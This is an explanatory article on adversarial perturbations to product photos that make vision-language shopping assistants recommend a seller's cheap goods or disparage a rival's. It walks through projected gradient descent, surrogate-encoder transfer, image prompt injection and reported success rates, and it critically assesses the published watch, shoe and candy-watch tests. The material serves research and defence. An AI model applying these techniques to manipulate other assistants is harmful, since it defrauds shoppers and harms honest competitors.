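# Altered product photos that change an AI shopping assistant's advice: promoting a seller's goods and sabotaging a competitor's

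## How a shopping assistant reads a product photo, and how the photo can be altered

An AI shopping assistant is a program that compares or recommends products for a user. A purchasing agent is a shopping assistant that also clicks and buys on the user's behalf. The assistants discussed here run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a product photo can influence their advice alongside the title, price and reviews. An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image's pixels that alters how a model interprets it. A person still sees the same item in the altered photo, but the model answers as if the photo showed a different one. A seller could use such a change to make a cheap product pass for a better one, or a competitor's product pass for a worse one.

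Shoppers already use such assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives "Help me choose between these three bikes" as a sample request. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced image uploads and side-by-side comparison of price, reviews and features for free and paying users.

### From the photo to the advice

Suppose a shopper shows an assistant photos of two watches and asks, "Which of these watches should I buy?" According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, most current VLMs process such a request in three steps. An image encoder turns each photo into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A projector then converts those numbers into the format that a language model uses for words. Finally, the language model takes the converted numbers and the shopper's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part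 of a word) at a time.

Google's open model Gemma 3 gives an idea of the scale. Its encoder has about 417 million parameters and works on images of 896 × 896 pixels, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. It cuts the image into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each patch; averaging over neighbouring patches then leaves 256 lists, or "visual tokens". Each one stands for a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Other models use other sizes: *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) puts LLaVA-1.5 at 576 visual tokens from a 336 × 336 image, and InternVL3.5 at 256 from a 448 × 448 one. (Strictly, then, the encoder produces a grid of lists. Researchers use "embedding" both for the grid and for a single list that summarises the whole picture.)

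All the language model's information about the watch, including its case, dial, strap and apparent brand, comes from these numbers. If the numbers for a cheap watch resemble those for a luxury watch, the model will probably describe a luxury watch, as confidently as if the photo showed one.

An embedding's numbers get their meaning from their position relative to other embeddings. The best-known encoders of this sort belong to CLIP, a family of public image and text encoders. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the developers take a batch of N pictures with their N captions and compute the cosine similarity of every picture to every caption, which fills an N × N table. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers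 point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The developers then adjust both encoders so that each picture scores highest with its own caption, and each caption with its own picture. After enough batches, the embedding of a diving watch photo lies close to the embedding of the words "a diving watch" and to those of other diving watch photos.

### What comes from pixels and what comes from text

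When the shopper uploads the photos, the assistant gets nearly all its information about the products from them. The shopper types only the question and any details about price or ratings. The photos may also contain words, such as a brand name on the dial, which current VLMs read well.

Some shopping assistants receive only the text extracted from a shop's web page. The shopping agent in *ZeroHero* (2026), a small language model that buys things in a simulated store, receives the text of the current page and a short record of its recent actions, so an altered photo cannot affect its decisions. Other assistants receive a screenshot and must read the title, price and star rating from the same image that contains the product photos. Mo, Liao and colleagues noted in *A Trembling House of Cards?* (2024) that developers had begun to build web agents that use screenshots instead of page code. A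 seller who alters a photo controls only that part of the screenshot, and the surrounding text stays legible.

In a third setting, a ranking model orders a catalogue before any products are compared. *MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test version built at Alibaba, with 100,000 products and 289 requests from the logs of a working shopping assistant. Its text search matches words against titles, categories, attributes and shop details, and returns up to ten products. Its image search computes embeddings for the shopper's photo and the catalogue photos, and returns the five closest matches. A model then checks each candidate's title, main image, attributes and any text found in its detail images against what the shopper asked for. A product's photo therefore affects both the image search, which uses only pixels, and the final check, which also uses text. The image search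 matters a good deal in practice, since 35.8% of the requests in the test set were for exactly the product in the shopper's photo.

Commercial systems disclose less. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the specification for merchants who send their catalogues to ChatGPT, requires nine fields per item: an ID, a title, a description, a web address, a brand, a seller name, the availability, the price and the address of one main image. OpenAI says on a help page that ChatGPT considers structured metadata, such as price and product description, among other factors when it selects products. The image requirement means that a photo accompanies each listing, but it doesn't establish that a model examines the pixels when it chooses what to show. A seller would have to find that out by trial.

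To work out the limits of altering a photo, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives in it, and ask what an honest answer about that imagined picture would be. Anything this attacker can't achieve, no perturbation can achieve either. For example, the attacker could make the model see a cheap watch as a Rolex but couldn't change a $50 price that the model receives as text, and the model might well warn about counterfeits instead of recommending a Rolex at that price.

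### How small changes add up

A digital photo stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any of these values may change, given as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for most photos but went up to 32/255 for medicine boxes, presumably because the models read the printed names so well.

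The perturbation budget is an imperfect proxy for invisibility. Zhang and colleagues concede that even at 4/255 or 8/255, an attentive viewer may notice faint patterns in a high-resolution image.

Why should 3% make any difference? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest model there is, and a toy version of their argument fits the watch. Let a model compute a "luxury score" for a photo by multiplying each colour value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The photo measures 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, which makes 150,528 values, and we scale them to run from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change adds about 0.0003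 to the score, which is nothing. But all of them push in the same direction:

$$150{,}528 \times \frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \approx 47$$

Now let the attacker change every value by the same 8/255, up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical net shift is the square root of 150,528 times the single step, or about 0.12. The two altered photos differ from the original by exactly the same amount at every point, yet one change is almost 400 times as effective as the other. For comparison, if the signs of the weights bear no relation to the picture, the unaltered photo itself would typically score within a few points of zero. (The sum flatters the attacker a little: a pure white background, which many product photos have, can only get darker.)

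If the weights have average size *m*, the image has *n* values, and each value can change by at most ε, the score can move by as much as ε × *m* × *n*. A larger image therefore allows a larger shift in the score without a larger change to any one value. Random noise has an expected effect of zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. They also tested a linear classifier on small, simple images of handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was 0.25, a quarter of the full range. In one example with a photograph and a much larger network, GoogLeNet, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

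Real encoders are not linear, though, and later work has cast some doubt on the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near a given image. In the networks it examined, an image and its altered version lay in different linear regions, and the network behaved less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one. The toy example still shows how thousands of negligible changes can add up to a large one, but it probably does not fully explain why deep networks are so easy to mislead.

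### Computing the change

In a real network, the effect of changing a colour value depends on the photo. An attacker therefore computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to each colour value would raise a chosen score. In the attacks that matter most here, the score is the similarity between the embedding of the seller's photo and the embedding of a target, which can be another picture or a piece of text. For instance, Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of a cheap watch to bring its embedding closer to that of a Rolex picture.

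The standard procedure is projected gradient descent. The attacker's program computes the gradient for the current version of the photo and moves every colour value one small step in the favourable direction. It then checks the budget, and pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. Then it repeats the whole thing many times. In symbols:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla S(x_k))\big)$$

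Here *x* is the original photo, *x*ₖ the version after *k* steps, *S* the score and α the size of a step. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, as in the toy example, and Π pulls the photo back within the allowed limit. The steps must be repeated because the favourable directions shift as the photo changes, which they would not do in a linear model.

An attack is harder when the model must write an exact sentence. Wang and colleagues tried to make four open models write exact sentences they had chosen. Plain projected gradient descent failed at this on LLaVA, and only a refined method succeeded, in about 90% of trials on average. The plain method was enough for Zhang and colleagues because they changed only what the photo resembled and did not try to control the model's wording. A seller doesn't need an exact sentence either, as long as the assistant recommends the right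 watch.

### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker needs the network's internal weights to compute a gradient. Researchers call an attack with this access white-box, and one without it black-box. Wang and colleagues used white-box attacks on models that anyone can download. The weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, so a seller would have to use a black-box attack against them.

To attack a closed model, the attacker computes the perturbation on a public model, called a surrogate, and hopes it also works on the closed one. A perturbation that works on a model other than the one it was computed on is said to transfer. Zhang and colleagues used several public CLIP encoders as surrogates, and the altered photos misled commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They think the perturbation carries traces of the target concept that many encoders respond to, rather than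 exploiting a quirk of one network. As evidence, when they optimised random noise towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking", the outline of a man with a cigarette appeared, along with fragments of the words.

Two further findings fit this reading. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents with a price limit, measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted (each study defines this differently). Against GPT-4o, the rate was 13% or 16% with a single surrogate encoder, 41% with two together and 45% with more. A change that works on several encoders at once is more likely to work on an unknown one. The rate also varied with the target model's encoder, from 82% for CLIP to 45% for SigLIP, the type in Gemma 3, and 39% for InternViT. The paper treats these figures as rounded and preliminary, so I'd rely on the direction of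 the gap but not its exact size.

Attacks still transfer to newer closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five of them, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and models from the GPT-5.6 family. Each model was tested on 1,000 image pairs. The strongest earlier method averaged about 45%.

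Such numbers depend heavily on what counts as success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that, under a strict similarity threshold of 0.8, its method succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 17.7% of cases and an older method in 2.1%. Changing a model's caption also doesn't show that an attack would change its recommendation. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) lists as a limitation that it scored image captions and left question answering and longer conversations to future work. Its method is also not designed for screenshots full of text, such as those of many shopping pages.

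These two problems have opposite implications for a seller. A loose match may be enough, because the advice only has to favour the product and need not name the target. But a caption test has no title, price or rating to contradict the picture. Transfer rates on captions therefore show that a seller without inside access can change what a closed model perceives, but experiments on shopping questions are needed to measure how often the advice changes as well.

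### Retouching, visible marks and hidden instructions

Sellers have always retouched their photos, for example by removing a scratch from a watch or warming the light. This influences both the shopper and the model by making the watch look nicer. A shopper who receives a scratched watch can compare it with the photo and spot the retouching. A perturbation doesn't visibly change the watch, so the same comparison wouldn't reveal it.

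A more closely related attack adds visible words or graphic symbols to the image. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) misled VLMs this way, in some cases with a success rate of 100%. The words did not have to name the false answer, because the models had learned from web images to associate certain logos and phrases with certain things. A shopper may see a small symbol in the corner of a product photo and think nothing of it.

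A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in content that the model processes, such as a line of text in a photo telling the assistant to recommend the product. The attack succeeds if the model obeys a command that did not come from the user. A perturbation contains no command, and the model still does what the shopper asked, but it bases its answer on a misreading of the photo. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse harmful or unauthorised requests does not help against perturbations, since the shopper's request is legitimate. They also cite earlier work in which image-based injections transferred unreliably between models, while changes to what a model recognises transferred much more consistently.

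Before any of these experiments, a 2024 position paper by Mo and colleagues surveyed possible attacks on language agents and worked through twelve scenarios, including one in which sellers alter their product images. In that scenario, a user asks a fictional shopping agent for cheap and comfortable summer T-shirts, and malicious sellers respond with misleading descriptions and fake reviews. They also retouch their product images to make inferior goods look more appealing or resemble expensive ones, and use prompt injection by placing messages in the image background that people cannot see. The scenario is a thought experiment, which the paper supports with reported attacks on GPT-4 but does not test. It does not include computed changes to an embedding, which require neither a more appealing photo nor a hidden message.

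### The parties

The seller usually controls only the photos and text of one listing. The seller does not choose the shopper's question, which rules out attacks that depend on a particular wording. When the advice changes in the seller's favor, a rival with a competing product loses the sale. A seller can also attack the rival's product directly, but this requires showing the assistant an altered picture of that product, and the seller normally can't edit the rival's listing.

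The marketplace and the assistant developer, which may be part of the same company, both handle a product photo between the seller and the shopper. The marketplace hosts the images and can inspect, resize or recompress them before anyone else gets them. The developer chooses the image encoder and decides whether the model works from page text, screenshots or both. A marketplace may not know which models will process its photos, and a developer whose assistant browses the open web can't control what sellers upload.

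The shopper asks the question and pays for the bad purchase. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack must both change the model's response in the attacker's favour and look unremarkable to an observer. For commercial fraud, they take the observer to be a human or automated auditor who may inspect the product image afterwards. If the photo passes for a routine upload, the seller can deny wrongdoing.

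## Promoting a cheap watch over a better one

The example of the cheap watch and the Rolex comes from a May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They asked commercial assistants which product to buy and recorded the advice, which the caption tests described above did not do. The shopping tests are a small part of the paper, and most of its statistics come from other tasks.

### Laundering authority

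Few shoppers take a seller's word that a $50 watch is the better buy, but they give the same claim much more weight when it comes from an assistant they consider neutral. Zhang and colleagues call their attack "AI authority laundering" because the attacker passes a falsehood through the model, and the shopper receives it as the model's honest assessment. The attack only works if shoppers trust the model's advice.

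The study assumes that the attacker controls the photo, can download public image encoders, and can send test pictures to the closed model like any other customer. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights, its architecture or the developer's hidden instructions, and can't see the shopper's side of the conversation. Any seller on a large marketplace with some technical skill is in this position.

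A model trained never to mislead shoppers may still recommend the Rolex if it takes one picture for a Rolex and the other for a G-Shock, and that recommendation would be honest given what it perceives. Zhang and colleagues consider such training irrelevant to their attack because safety training affects how a model responds to what it perceives, while the attack changes what it perceives.

One of their observations suggests that this may be slightly too strong. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated portrait of a woman next to a copy altered to resemble a man, and Claude described two different people. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 made the same mistake. But when the researchers asked which picture had been altered, all the models picked the right one, citing visible noise, though they still didn't recognise it as a copy of the other. The models could evidently detect the tampering but didn't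 mention it until asked. A developer could perhaps train a model to look for such noise unprompted, although an attacker might then find a change that leaves less of it.

### Planning: what should the model see?

The attack has two stages. In the first, before changing any pixels, the attacker chooses a target, which is a picture or phrase whose accurate description would lead the assistant to give the desired advice. For the cheap watch, the researchers chose a photo of a Rolex Submariner. If a model would recommend a Submariner over a G-Shock, the attacker only has to make it mistake the cheap watch for a Submariner.

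Some goals have no suitable target image. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a model with web access to announce the death of Elon Musk. No picture makes "Elon Musk" an honest answer to "Who died today?", since the model can check the news. An attacker who also controls the question can get around this. Zhang and colleagues used a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire as the visible picture and a portrait of Musk as the target, and asked Grok, xAI's assistant, "who is it?" Grok correctly named the man it perceived, and a person reading the headline would take the answer as confirmation that Musk had died.

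A seller can't choose the shopper's question, so the target has to suit whatever shoppers ask. A Rolex is a good target if the shopper asks which watch is better, but probably a poor one if the shopper wants a watch to wear on a building site. The choice also depends on the model's preferences. A model that rates the G-Shock as better value than a real Rolex will recommend the G-Shock even if the attack works perfectly. The researchers note that an attacker often has to probe these preferences before choosing a target.

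### Execution: moving the embedding

In the second stage, the attacker searches for a version of the photo that public encoders place as close as possible to the target:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(f_i(x),\, f_i(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x*₀ is the original photo of the cheap watch, *t* is the photo of the Rolex, and *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the encoders. Each term of the sum is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings that one encoder produces. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. The search uses the projected gradient descent described earlier, with random transformations of the picture to improve transfer.

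An example with invented numbers shows the benefit of adding up the similarities from several encoders. Suppose three encoders each give the unaltered cheap watch a similarity of 0.60 to the Rolex, for a total of 1.80. A change that exploits a quirk of the first encoder might raise its value to 0.95 and leave the others at 0.60, for a total of 2.15. Another change might raise all three to 0.80, for a total of 2.40. The search selects the second change, which is also more likely to transfer.

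But a high sum doesn't guarantee that the encoders agree. Values of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50 add up to 2.46 and would win, even though the third encoder now scores the photo as less like a Rolex than before. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a penalty for disagreement between encoders. It also compares the final layers of public encoders with those of two open VLMs and finds that the last layer, the only one most earlier attacks use, is not always the closest match. Its attack therefore works on several late layers at once.

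The ETH method has none of these refinements. Zhang and colleagues chose a basic technique, about a decade old, to establish a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

Their attack also benefits from changing a perception instead of planting a command. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes perturbations that make a web agent carry out a chosen action. A perturbation computed on the open model Phi-3 Vision succeeded in 88.3% of trials on its close relative Phi-3.5 Vision, but in only 15% on LLaVA 1.6 and 4.5% on LLaVA 1.5. The ETH perturbations were computed on public CLIP encoders and also worked on commercial models from several developers. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but their results differ in the direction that Zhang and colleagues would expect.

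### The watches

The main promotion test compared a $50 watch from an entry-level brand with a Casio G-Shock that retails for $440. Zhang and colleagues gave photos of the two to six models (Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and asked for buying advice. All six recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the photo of the cheap watch to match the embedding of the Submariner, which retails for about $10,000, all six recommended the cheap watch instead.

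The before-and-after comparison is fairly convincing. The models did not favor the cheap watch before its photo was altered, and the G-Shock's photo stayed the same. In principle, any disturbance of the cheap watch's photo could have caused the reversal, and a copy with the same amount of random noise would have tested this. But random noise has little effect on an embedding, and it is hard to see why it would make six different models favor the watch.

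The result applies to advice based on photos, without the title and price that a shopping page would add.

### The shoes

In the second case, a user posts photos of two pairs of shoes, one new and one worn out, and asks Grok which to buy. The researchers altered the photo of the worn-out, unbranded pair to resemble Nike Air Jordans, and Grok recommended that pair.

Visible wear is an obvious reason not to buy shoes, so in one respect the shoe test is harder than the watch test. But it involved only one assistant, and the budget was 16/255, twice the 8/255 that Zhang and colleagues usually used. In their tests on photos of public figures, the same doubling raised the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 22% to 72%. A larger budget also makes the change easier to see, so the shoe test doesn't show whether a less visible change would have been enough.

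### The candy watch

The third case involved ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in. Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of a toy watch made of candy to resemble an Apple Watch, then substituted it for one product's picture in a screenshot of the top Amazon results for "smart watch". When they asked Atlas for a recommendation, it chose the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than its competitors.

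This result is the most striking of the three, but it also has the most gaps. The researchers asked about only the first three watches, so a random choice would have picked the candy watch a third of the time. They report no baseline, such as Atlas's answer with an unaltered picture of the candy watch in the same place. Although the search was for smartwatches, they asked Atlas for a "luxury watch", which probably steered it towards whichever product looked most expensive. They also limited its answer to left, middle or right, so it had little room to express doubts that might have appeared in a longer answer.

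The researchers describe replacing only the picture, so the title, price and rating presumably still belonged to a real smartwatch and supported what the altered picture suggested. A real seller of candy watches would also have to call the product a smartwatch in the title, and a marketplace can check that claim without knowing anything about perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues call the test a realistic deployment scenario. The assistant was realistic, since Atlas is a real product, but the shop was less so. There was no live listing, and the picture never went through Amazon's upload process, which may resize or compress images. The researchers report that a screenshot of any altered picture in their paper is enough to mislead reverse image search, so the alterations can survive some degradation. But reverse image search is a different system with a different task, and one successful screenshot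 can't show how often a listing would succeed.

### How far three examples go

Each of these cases is a single demonstration. The researchers don't report a success rate over many products, or how often each model gave the same advice when they repeated the question. The paper's headline success rate of 22% to 100% comes from other tasks. In the abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to tests on mistaken identity and evading content filters.

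A single success is compatible with a wide range of success rates. If the method worked on only 5% of product photos, a single attempt would still succeed one time in twenty. Three successes in three attempts would rule out only rates below about 37% at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is roughly 0.05. Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes a random sample, and the researchers chose the pictures and targets by hand to illustrate a range of outcomes. The six models that agreed on the watches all received the same altered photo, so their agreement shows that this photo transfers well between models but is little evidence that another would.

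Another experiment in the paper gives a better idea of how often the method changes a verdict. The researchers took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the first moon landing, and altered each to match the embedding of the words "fake news". They asked six models five times per photo whether the event was real. With 40 answers per model, the share that called the event fake was:

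| Model | Called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

According to the paper's text, the attack fooled every model except Claude in most cases, but Qwen's figure is slightly below half. For seven of the eight photos, each model labeled the event fake in at least one of five attempts.

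These results suggest caution about the watch result. Models differ a lot in how easily the method misleads them, so the unanimous reversal may be partly due to a favourable pair of pictures. The same model can also give different answers to the same question about the same photo. A model that chose the cheap watch once might choose the G-Shock next time, and a seller would care about how often it chooses the cheap watch overall.

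However, a seller needs only one photo that works for a listing, not a method that works on most photos. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can prepare several versions, test them through a model's public interface and publish the best one. If each version independently had a 20% chance of success, ten versions would give an 89% chance that at least one works. The versions are probably not independent, because when one change to a photo fails, the next may fail too, but retrying would still help. In this respect, their results understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

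The chosen photo must work for many shoppers, who ask different questions, compare different rival products and may be using a newer AI model next month. The ETH tests kept all of these fixed. They show that an altered photo can reverse a recommendation without special access or a new technique, but they don't measure what share of a shop's customers would get the wrong advice.

### When the answer names the wrong brand

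Because the model reports what it perceives, it may also mention the product that the photo imitates. Grok justified choosing the worn-out shoes by citing their "Air Jordan styling". The shoes are unbranded, so a shopper who reads this has reason to look again.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing with medicine. They altered a photo of the painkiller Tylenol to resemble Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. When they asked whether it was safe during pregnancy, Grok advised against it and mentioned Roaccutane in a long explanation. When they asked for a single sentence, Grok left out the explanation but still wrongly advised against the drug.

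This is a weakness for the seller because the shopper decides how long the answer should be, and a shopper who asks for reasons is more likely to learn that something is wrong than one who only wants a name. Atlas was told to say only left, middle or right, which may explain why its short answer didn't mention Apple or any other brand.

It would be unwise to rely on this, though, because "Air Jordan styling" can pass for a comment on the design and may even reassure a shopper. The researchers did not test how many people notice such a slip. They point out that an attack can benefit the attacker even if it fools only some users. If a purchasing agent buys the product without showing its reasoning, nobody reads the explanation.

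### The report to xAI

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI on 3 February 2026 through its public channel for reporting security problems. They chose xAI because Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, which made it the most prominent affected product. They offered to wait two months before publishing. xAI had not replied by the time the paper appeared.

The report to xAI predates most of the models in the paper. According to the paper's reference list, xAI released Grok 4.2 two weeks later, on 17 February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March. The attack worked on both, so xAI's next model was still vulnerable after the report. The paper's disclosure statement does not mention a report to OpenAI or Amazon, although the Atlas test used OpenAI's browser and Amazon's search results.

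### Newer models

No independent group seems to have repeated the watch, shoe or Atlas tests, and the companies concerned do not seem to have published a reply. Several teams have tried similar attacks on newer models, but they asked the models to describe pictures rather than advise on what to buy.

The most useful of these tests makes it possible to follow the same attack across model generations. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* used the same 1,000 image pairs for each model, with a budget of 16/255. An attempt counted as a success if the model's caption for the altered picture was at least half similar to its caption for the target, as judged by another model. The table compares its new attack with an older one, MPCAttack:

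| Model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

OpenAI's newer model resisted both attacks better than its predecessor. Anthropic's improved a little, and Google's was slightly easier to mislead. The choice of attack made a clear difference in every row, and on GPT-5.6 Sol the newer attack succeeded almost twice as often as the older one. A seller using the basic ETH method might therefore do considerably worse on the latest OpenAI models than the watch test suggests, while one who keeps up with the research would see a much smaller drop in success.

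Nie and colleagues tested their attack on models close to those in the ETH study. It succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 77.2% of cases, against 29.1% for an earlier method that used the same three public encoders. The rates were 81.6% and 42.8% on Claude 4.6, and 80.9% and 38.2% on Gemini 3.1. One altered picture also misled six commercial models when the researchers asked questions about it instead of requesting a description, which is closer to how people use a shopping assistant. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably weaken the effect and sometimes strengthened it. This fits the watch test, in which ChatGPT was in its "thinking" mode, since a model that has mistaken a cheap watch for a Rolex may not correct the error by reasoning further.

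An attacker can also use a model's answers to choose which parts of a picture to alter. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture, observed how a model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected the description most. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they report success rates of up to 97% when they probed the attacked model and up to 93% when they probed a public model instead. These are best cases, not averages, but they suggest that attackers can do well without sending any test pictures to the company whose model they are attacking.

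In *Beyond Random Starts*, the most recent test, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose a perturbation, which an existing attack then refines. This also helped against the newest generation of models, raising the success rate of the strongest existing attack they tried by 4.4 percentage points on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

To get from captions to shopping advice, it helps to split the attack's chance of success in two:

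$$P(\text{recommended}) \approx P(\text{target perceived}) \times P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{target perceived})$$

The caption tests estimate the first factor, which is about 61% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer attack. If the model would recommend a real Rolex over the G-Shock nine times out of ten, the seller could expect to win about 55% of the time. The figure would be higher if the model also recommended the watch after mistaking it for some other expensive diving watch. A visible price of $50 would probably lower the second factor.

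## Sabotaging a rival's product

A seller could make a rival's product look worse instead of making its own look better. Zhang and colleagues tried this with one pair of smartwatches.

### The Apple Watch and the candy watch

The researchers showed their six models a photo of a $280 Samsung Galaxy Watch 8 and one of a $400 Apple Watch Series 11. Every model recommended the Apple Watch. They then altered the Apple photo with the same method as before, using a toy watch made of candy as the target, and most of the models switched to the Samsung.

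It is unclear exactly how many of the six models switched. The researchers write "most" in the main text and an appendix but "all" in the caption of the figure showing ChatGPT's answer, and they don't list the answers by model. The safer figure is "most", which means at least four.

The paper gives the perturbation budget as 4/255, half the usual value. This is also uncertain, because another appendix cites the same figure when discussing how visible the changes are at 8/255.

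As with the cheap watch, the researchers report no comparison with random noise. The omission matters more here because a grainy photo could make a good watch look like a poor copy, whereas noise is unlikely to make a cheap watch look luxurious. At 4/255 the grain would be very faint, so it probably didn't cause the result, but testing the Apple photo with random noise added would have settled the question.

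The choice in the sabotage test was also closer to begin with. The Apple Watch cost only about 1.4 times as much as the Samsung, while the G-Shock in the promotion test cost almost nine times as much as the cheap watch. A close decision is probably easier to reverse, so the lower budget in the sabotage test doesn't prove that sabotage is easier than promotion.

### Losing an identity and gaining a chosen one

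Better evidence comes from the study's tests on faces. Zhang and colleagues took photos of ten celebrities, among them Taylor Swift and Jackie Chan, and altered each photo nine times, once towards each of the other nine people. They showed the resulting 90 pictures to four models and asked who was in them. (They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people.) The budget was 8/255. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two:

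| Model | Did not name the true person | Named the attacker's chosen person | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% | 62.2% |

Gemini, for example, failed to name the true person in 76 of the 90 pictures. It named the chosen person in only 20 of those, and in the other 56 it named somebody else or gave no name.

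A simplified example helps explain the gap. Since cosine similarity depends only on direction, we can treat each embedding as an arrow. Suppose a model recognises an object whenever the arrow for its photo lies within 30° of the arrow for a typical photo of that object, and the arrows for the original and the target are 90° apart. To stop the model recognising the original, an attacker only has to turn its arrow by a little over 30°, in any direction. To make the model recognise it as the target, the attacker must turn the arrow by at least 60° in one particular direction. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so few of the directions in which the arrow can turn lead to the target.

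The gap shrinks when the original and the target are alike. If their arrows are only 60° apart, a turn of 30° towards the target is enough for both purposes. The face tests give this some support, since the attack succeeded more often when the two people were the same gender. But the groups were small, and Zhang and colleagues warn that pose, facial angle, skin tone or photo composition may account for part of the difference.

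### From faces to products

The same asymmetry may hold for products, but this is an inference. Telling one face from another is a fine distinction, and a model may fail to make it while still identifying a woman with blonde hair. Likewise, a model that no longer recognises an Apple Watch may still identify it as a good smartwatch.

A test on everyday objects narrows the gap between faces and products. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, altered 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. In one experiment they pushed each photo's embedding as far as possible from where it started. In another they pulled it towards the embedding of a second, randomly chosen photo. They then asked the attacked model for a one-sentence description, and a separate language model judged whether the attack had worked. With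 a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the results were:

| Model | Lost the original content | Described the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Quadrupling the budget raised the success rate for the chosen picture to 25.0% on Qwen, but on Phi the rate fell slightly, to 1.6%. Attacks on Phi therefore almost always succeeded in destroying a description but almost never in imposing one.

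These figures probably exaggerate the asymmetry a seller would face. The random pairs often had little in common, such as a dog in a meadow and a bedside lamp, whereas a saboteur can choose a target that resembles the rival's product. The judge may also have counted some harmless differences in wording as lost content. Because the attack was white-box and all four models are small and open, the experiment doesn't show how often such damage would transfer to a commercial assistant.

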